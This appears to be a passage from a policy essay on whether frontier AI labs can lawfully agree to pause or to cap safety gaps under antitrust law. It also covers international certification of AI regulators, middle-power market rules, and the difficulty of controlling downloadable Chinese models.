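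Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A joint pause in developing new models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

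Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy.

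The legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the terms that would make it effective, such as verification and penalties for defectors, also prove that an agreement exists.

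A private cap on the safety gap would have the same problem. The members would have to share scores, agree on a permitted gap and act when a member fell too far behind. If the remedy were to delay that member's next model, competitors would be deciding together when one of them could sell it. An agreement to share information about attacks would be much safer, and an agreement on common tests would probably fall somewhere in between.

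Antitrust law also protects against agreements between firms to hold standards down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases any better than the law required. The article also reports that Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, thinks AI labs could face similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

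A government could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the rule itself. Felstead points out that companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Governments can also agree on the rule among themselves, as they did at Maastricht.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

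OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the other two companies did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim that no waiver is needed is OpenAI's. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says that the safety talks did not appear to cover a broader agreement to slow down.

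Three weeks later, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible if companies can discuss safety techniques under existing law but need protection to agree on the pace of development. Lehane's statement is therefore weak evidence that developers could lawfully enforce a cap on one another.

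Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. He argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration, so there is nothing to exempt. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern and referred to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement covers information such as the signatures of known attacks and wouldn't obviously extend to release dates or training budgets.

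Smaller competitors have their own reasons to object. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a cap designed by the leading labs could favor them.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most of its antitrust experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. A third expert rejected the whole approach and wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release, which would make agreements between companies less necessary.

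Guidance is seriously limited because it binds only the agencies that issue it. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint as relying almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs agree AI needs to slow down but object to private companies controlling how it does.

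A public statement of support is much weaker than a contract, so the suit may well fail, but it still makes open discussion of a joint limit riskier. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal was added to an annual defence bill. The exemption would help an inspector or standards body learn about dangers, but it wouldn't let competitors impose a limit on the gap.

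### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries for how well they regulate civilian AI, as ICAO audits aviation regulators. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, and each writes them into its own law.
2. The international body checks whether a country has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them.
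3. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to them.
4. After some lead time, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified at all.

The last step is clever because sanctions normally need governments to agree to punish someone, and each would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. The EU's reversed voting had the same purpose, but it did not lead to a fine for Spain or Portugal. Trade restrictions that customs officers apply automatically might hold up better because they don't need a minister's approval. Trager and colleagues also accept that if one key market left, others might follow.

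Certifying governments rather than companies also helps protect secrets. An international inspector inside OpenAI or DeepSeek could pass what it learned to a rival state, and countries are believed to have used the UN's nuclear agency to learn technical secrets. Under Trager's design, a developer would deal mainly with its own country's regulator, and the international body would examine the regulator. But foreigners would then know less about each company, so they could not tell how far a given developer was behind the leaders.

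A country's certificate can be misleading about its companies. The EU would probably qualify, so Mistral would keep its access despite coming last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The United States might not, because its federal safeguards for frontier AI were still largely voluntary in November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. If certifiers refused it, they would shut out Anthropic, which scored highest in the index. Port inspectors handle a similar problem by using a ship's flag to decide how closely to look, then examining the ship itself. AI would need a similar second check on each model.

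*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. These countries would pool testing facilities and aim to prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The United States and China wouldn't need to join. The requirements would apply to each developer directly, so Anthropic could comply even if its government did nothing.

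The leverage could be considerable. Suppose these countries supplied a quarter of the revenue of a company earning $40 billion a year. Exclusion would cost it $10 billion a year, more than eight times the EU's maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Members would have to stay united, though, and the American government has pressed its allies to deregulate. It could retaliate against a ban on an American model with tariffs, a risk that governments don't face when they regulate their own companies. The middle powers' businesses would also lose access to the best models for as long as the ban lasted.

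Either scheme would work better as a minimum standard than as a limit on how far developers can fall behind the leader. Governments can agree on a list of tests and check that a developer has passed them. If every developer's obligations depended on the leader's score, American companies would set the legal requirements for Indian or Chinese ones, which few governments would accept.

### Chinese developers and downloadable models

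China's government has ample power over its own developers. Since 2023 it has required public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, though those rules focus heavily on the content the services produce. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing would give up little by accepting a minimum standard.

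A state would need a reason to accept a certificate issued by others. In his essay, Amodei presented his plan partly as a way to slow China and widen the American lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, responded by calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Financial Action Task Force faces a milder form of this complaint, since its 40 or so members grade about 200 jurisdictions.

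Chips are the obvious reward for certification, because Chinese developers want more advanced ones. But the United States already restricts them for reasons unrelated to how carefully a Chinese company tests its models. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports. If China met the standard and still could not buy the chips, certification would offer it little beyond access to customers.

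Access to customers matters less to developers like DeepSeek and Z.ai because they let anyone download their most advanced models. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Airlines need airports and ships need ports, but anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without further permission, using far less computing power than it took to create.

An import rule could still reach large businesses. It could require a bank or hospital in a certified country to show which model its software relies on, much as timber merchants document where their wood came from. Trager and colleagues suggest that digital products can be marked in a similar way. A small company could easily remove the mark or fail to mention that it had adapted a Chinese model, and a criminal would ignore the rule. The licences Trager and colleagues propose for data centres with more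 than 1,000 advanced chips would catch someone running a model on a very large scale, but not someone using a few machines of their own.

A cap on the gap has an extra problem with downloadable models, because the minimum score is meant to rise as the leaders improve. Suppose Alder scores 9, the permitted gap is 3, and Cedar releases a downloadable model that scores exactly 6. If Alder then improves to 10, the minimum rises to 7. A regulator could make Cedar improve its next model, but the copies already in circulation would stay at 6, or fall lower when users remove the safeguards. If Cedar hosted the model instead, the regulator could order it to update the version that everyone uses.

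Control over a downloadable model is dependable only before its release. The developer's own government can act then, as can anyone who supplies the chips or rents out the computing power for training. After release, foreign regulators can act only against businesses that use the model. So for a Chinese model with published weights, a cap on the gap in safety practice would depend on Beijing applying it, whatever other countries had agreed.
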